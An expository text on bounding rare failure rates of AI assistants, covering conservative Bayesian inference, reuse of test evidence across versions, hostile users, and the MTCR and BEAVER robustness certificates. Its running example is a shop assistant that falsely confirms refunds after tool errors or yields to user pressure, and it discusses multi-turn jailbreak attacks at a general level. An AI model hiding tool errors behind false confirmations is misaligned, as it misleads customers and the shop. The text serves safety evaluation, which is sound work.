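Most of the budget should go to the plain sample. Doubling that sample halves the upper limit, but no number of targeted conversations can raise the lower limit above 2 in 100,000, because they produce only mode A failures. If the testers also found mode B, in which the assistant gives in to pressure, the lower limit would rise to nearly 10 in 100,000, and the gap between the limits would shrink to a factor of about three. After a few hundred targeted conversations, it is therefore better to look for other failure modes than to measure mode A more precisely.

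### After a repair

Once the developers fix mode A, neither limit applies. The lower limit may be too high, because the repaired assistant may never hide a tool error. The upper limit may be too low, because the repair could have caused new failures. Salako and colleagues note that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs and occasionally make a system less reliable. There is more reason for caution with language models, because retraining a model or rewording its instructions can affect its replies to every customer.

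According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), evidence for a reliability claim has to come from the same version of the software, and each new version of a vehicle's software needs some road testing.

Rerunning the conversations that failed is a useful first check, but the repair may work only for those. Fresh conversations with tool errors are a better test. If the repaired assistant completes 3,000 of them without a false confirmation, the rule of three limits its failure rate after a tool error to 1 in 1,000. Tool errors occur in 1% of conversations, so Mode A can account for at most 1 failure in 100,000 conversations overall.

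Setting a limit on the rate of all failures requires a new plain sample. Another 10,000 conversations without a failure would again give a limit of 3 in 10,000. If that sample reveals a mode B failure and the developers fix it, the count of failure-free conversations starts again from zero.

### Using what the developers already know

Starting again after every release is expensive and ignores what the developers already knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can express that knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results. But when a test finds few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

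*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The assessor makes one or two statements about the failure rate, and the method uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to autonomous vehicles. Let $a$ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the failure rate is at most some ambitious target $\varepsilon$. The assessor wants to claim a less ambitious limit $b$. The worst prior puts probability $a$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is therefore at least

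$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Under the conservative method, after 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 275 million miles, about four times as many, although their 95% is a confidence level, not a degree of belief. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the conservative method requires 476 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

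The method also cannot support a limit below $\varepsilon$, however much testing is done, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates. Failures greatly increase the amount of testing needed. To support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor who was 90% sure at the start would need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand.

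In the refund example, suppose the testers are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. They could then claim a limit of 1 in 10,000 after about 8,300 conversations without a failure, instead of 30,000. But an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the claimed limit, would pass the shorter test 19% of the time and the longer one only 0.2% of the time.

The saving is therefore only as reliable as the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on a separate safety system simple enough to verify. For the shop, this could be a small program that checks the database before any refund confirmation reaches the customer. Justifying 90% confidence in the language model alone is much harder.

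### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Conservative Bayesian inference can also use evidence from an older version. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the strong prior belief about the target applies only to the old version.

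Testers would also be mistaken to reuse their beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is too optimistic even if the new version is certainly better.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the old assistant never fails and a 50% chance that it fails in 10% of conversations. If the old assistant never fails, neither does the new one; otherwise, the new one fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations. The new assistant is therefore never worse. After it completes 10,000 conversations without failing, a failure rate of 10% is practically impossible, so anyone who applied their beliefs about the old assistant to the new one would conclude that it never fails. But there is still a 27% chance that it fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations.

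Recent work suggests that old evidence still helps after conditions change, but only a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its numerical example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced about 120 summer ones. The paper keeps the software the same and leaves software updates to future work.

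A shop should also record the type of each failure, as well as the number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even a conservative analysis can be dangerously optimistic if the data show that failures occurred but not what type they were.

### Users who want the failure

All the upper limits so far assume that users follow the reference distribution, which hostile users do not. A claim about every user has to hold for the most effective strategy anyone could use. If testers find an attack that works in 20% of conversations, the failure probability under the most effective strategy is at least 20%. If none of their attacks work, they still have no upper limit on that probability, because someone else may find a better attack.

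Testers can still limit the overall failure rate if they know that at most a share $h$ of users are hostile. Even if those users always succeed, the overall rate is at most

$$\theta_U + h,$$

where $\theta_U$ is the upper limit for ordinary users. If $\theta_U$ is 3 in 10,000 and one user in 1,000 is hostile, the overall limit is 13 in 10,000. Most of it comes from the hostile users, and their share could rise quickly if someone published a trick for getting false refund confirmations.

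Hostile users can also keep trying. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training safer models, considers a conversation in which each turn has at least a probability $p$ of failure if no earlier turn has failed. The chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is then at least $1-(1-p)^T$. The same calculation works for separate conversations. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 conversations. If a customer needs only one false confirmation, limiting the number of attempts may protect the shop more than somewhat lowering the failure rate.

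The *union bound* gives an upper limit on the risk from repeated attempts. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each turn fails with probability at most $\delta$, a conversation of $T$ turns fails with probability at most $T\delta$, whether or not the turns are independent.

Under the union bound, keeping the risk of failure over 8 turns below 1 in 10,000 requires a limit of 1 in 80,000 for each turn. Establishing that limit by plain sampling would take about 240,000 conversations without a failure, eight times as many as testing whole conversations directly. The union bound is more useful when the limit for each turn comes from a proof that holds for every user.

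### MTCR: a certificate for several turns

The guarantee from Liu and colleagues, Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR), covers only small edits to a reference message. They tested six models with harmful requests and allowed edits of up to five characters.

The certified probability of staying safe for five turns ranged from 28% for Vicuna-7B to 55% for GPT-4o. For ten turns, it ranged from 8% to 32%, so even GPT-4o's certificate allows a failure probability of up to 68%. These bounds may help compare models under attack, but they are thousands of times too loose to support a claim about a rare failure.

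The certificate also depends on assumptions that the experiments do not establish:

- The groups of conversation states must together include every safe state. Liu and colleagues built the groups from 500 safe conversations and set their boundaries so that about a tenth of the states in each group fall outside. They acknowledge that the groups may not cover the states an attacker would reach.
- The combined bound uses a property called *safety persistence*: from any safe state, the next turn must be likely to stay safe without moving much closer to a failure, whatever the user does within the permitted edits. They estimated that likelihood from 100 samples per group. An average over samples can be high even if one unusual state is very dangerous.

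The sample size would be a problem even if all 100 samples were safe. The rule of three would still allow a failure rate of up to 3% per turn, and at that rate, the probability of no failures over 8 turns is only about 78%.

Liu and colleagues point out that the models were safer in practice than the certificates required, even under an attack that escalates over several turns. Over ten turns of that attack, GPT-4o's observed safety rate was 62%, compared with the certified 32%. The margin is so wide that the observed rate would probably have exceeded the certified one even if the assumptions were wrong. The attack also followed fixed templates, which the researchers describe as weaker than the original adaptive version.

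### BEAVER: exact limits for one reply

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid sampling error by working through the possible replies to a single prompt. Their program treats the replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token:

1. Take the most probable branch that the program has not yet resolved.
2. If the reply is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add those branches.
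3. If the reply is finished, have the judge mark it as acceptable or as a failure.
4. Repeat until every unresolved branch is sufficiently improbable or the computing budget runs out.

Let $V$ be the total probability of the replies marked as failures and $U$ that of the unresolved branches. The failure probability must satisfy

$$V \le P_{\text{fail}} \le V + U.$$

This is a real upper bound, and it holds no matter when the program stops. But the program needs the model's token probabilities, and the judge must always give the same verdict on the same reply. The bound applies only to text drawn from the model's unadjusted probabilities, so it doesn't cover a service that changes them before picking a token.

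The bounds are also still far too wide for rare failures. Wadhwa and colleagues limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens and called a prompt safe if at most 10% of the probability went to failures. Even so, in a test for insecure code, they could not classify 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts, depending on the model. In a test for toxic text with Qwen3-4B, the unresolved branches held an average of 22% of the probability. An upper bound of 1 in 10,000 would require reducing that share to 0.01% or less.

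Longer replies make this much harder. If each token adds an average of 0.5 nats of randomness, a 32-token reply has about $e^{16}$, or 9 million, typical versions, and a 100-token reply has about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$.

BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same computing budget. However, the sampling method added up the probabilities of the distinct replies it saw instead of counting how often failures occurred. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough for about 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 16 of them were failures, a Clopper–Pearson interval would show with 95% confidence that the prompt fails more than 10% of the time. BEAVER offers certainty instead of 95% confidence, but that advantage matters less when failures are this common.

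The shop could use BEAVER to check one short reply after a fixed conversation, such as the assistant's answer to a particular customer's third demand. To generalize to other customers, it would have to sample many such conversations, which brings back sampling error. Wadhwa and colleagues sample 300 prompts per task. Even if all 300 had been safe, the upper bound from the rule of three on the share of unsafe prompts would still have been 1%.
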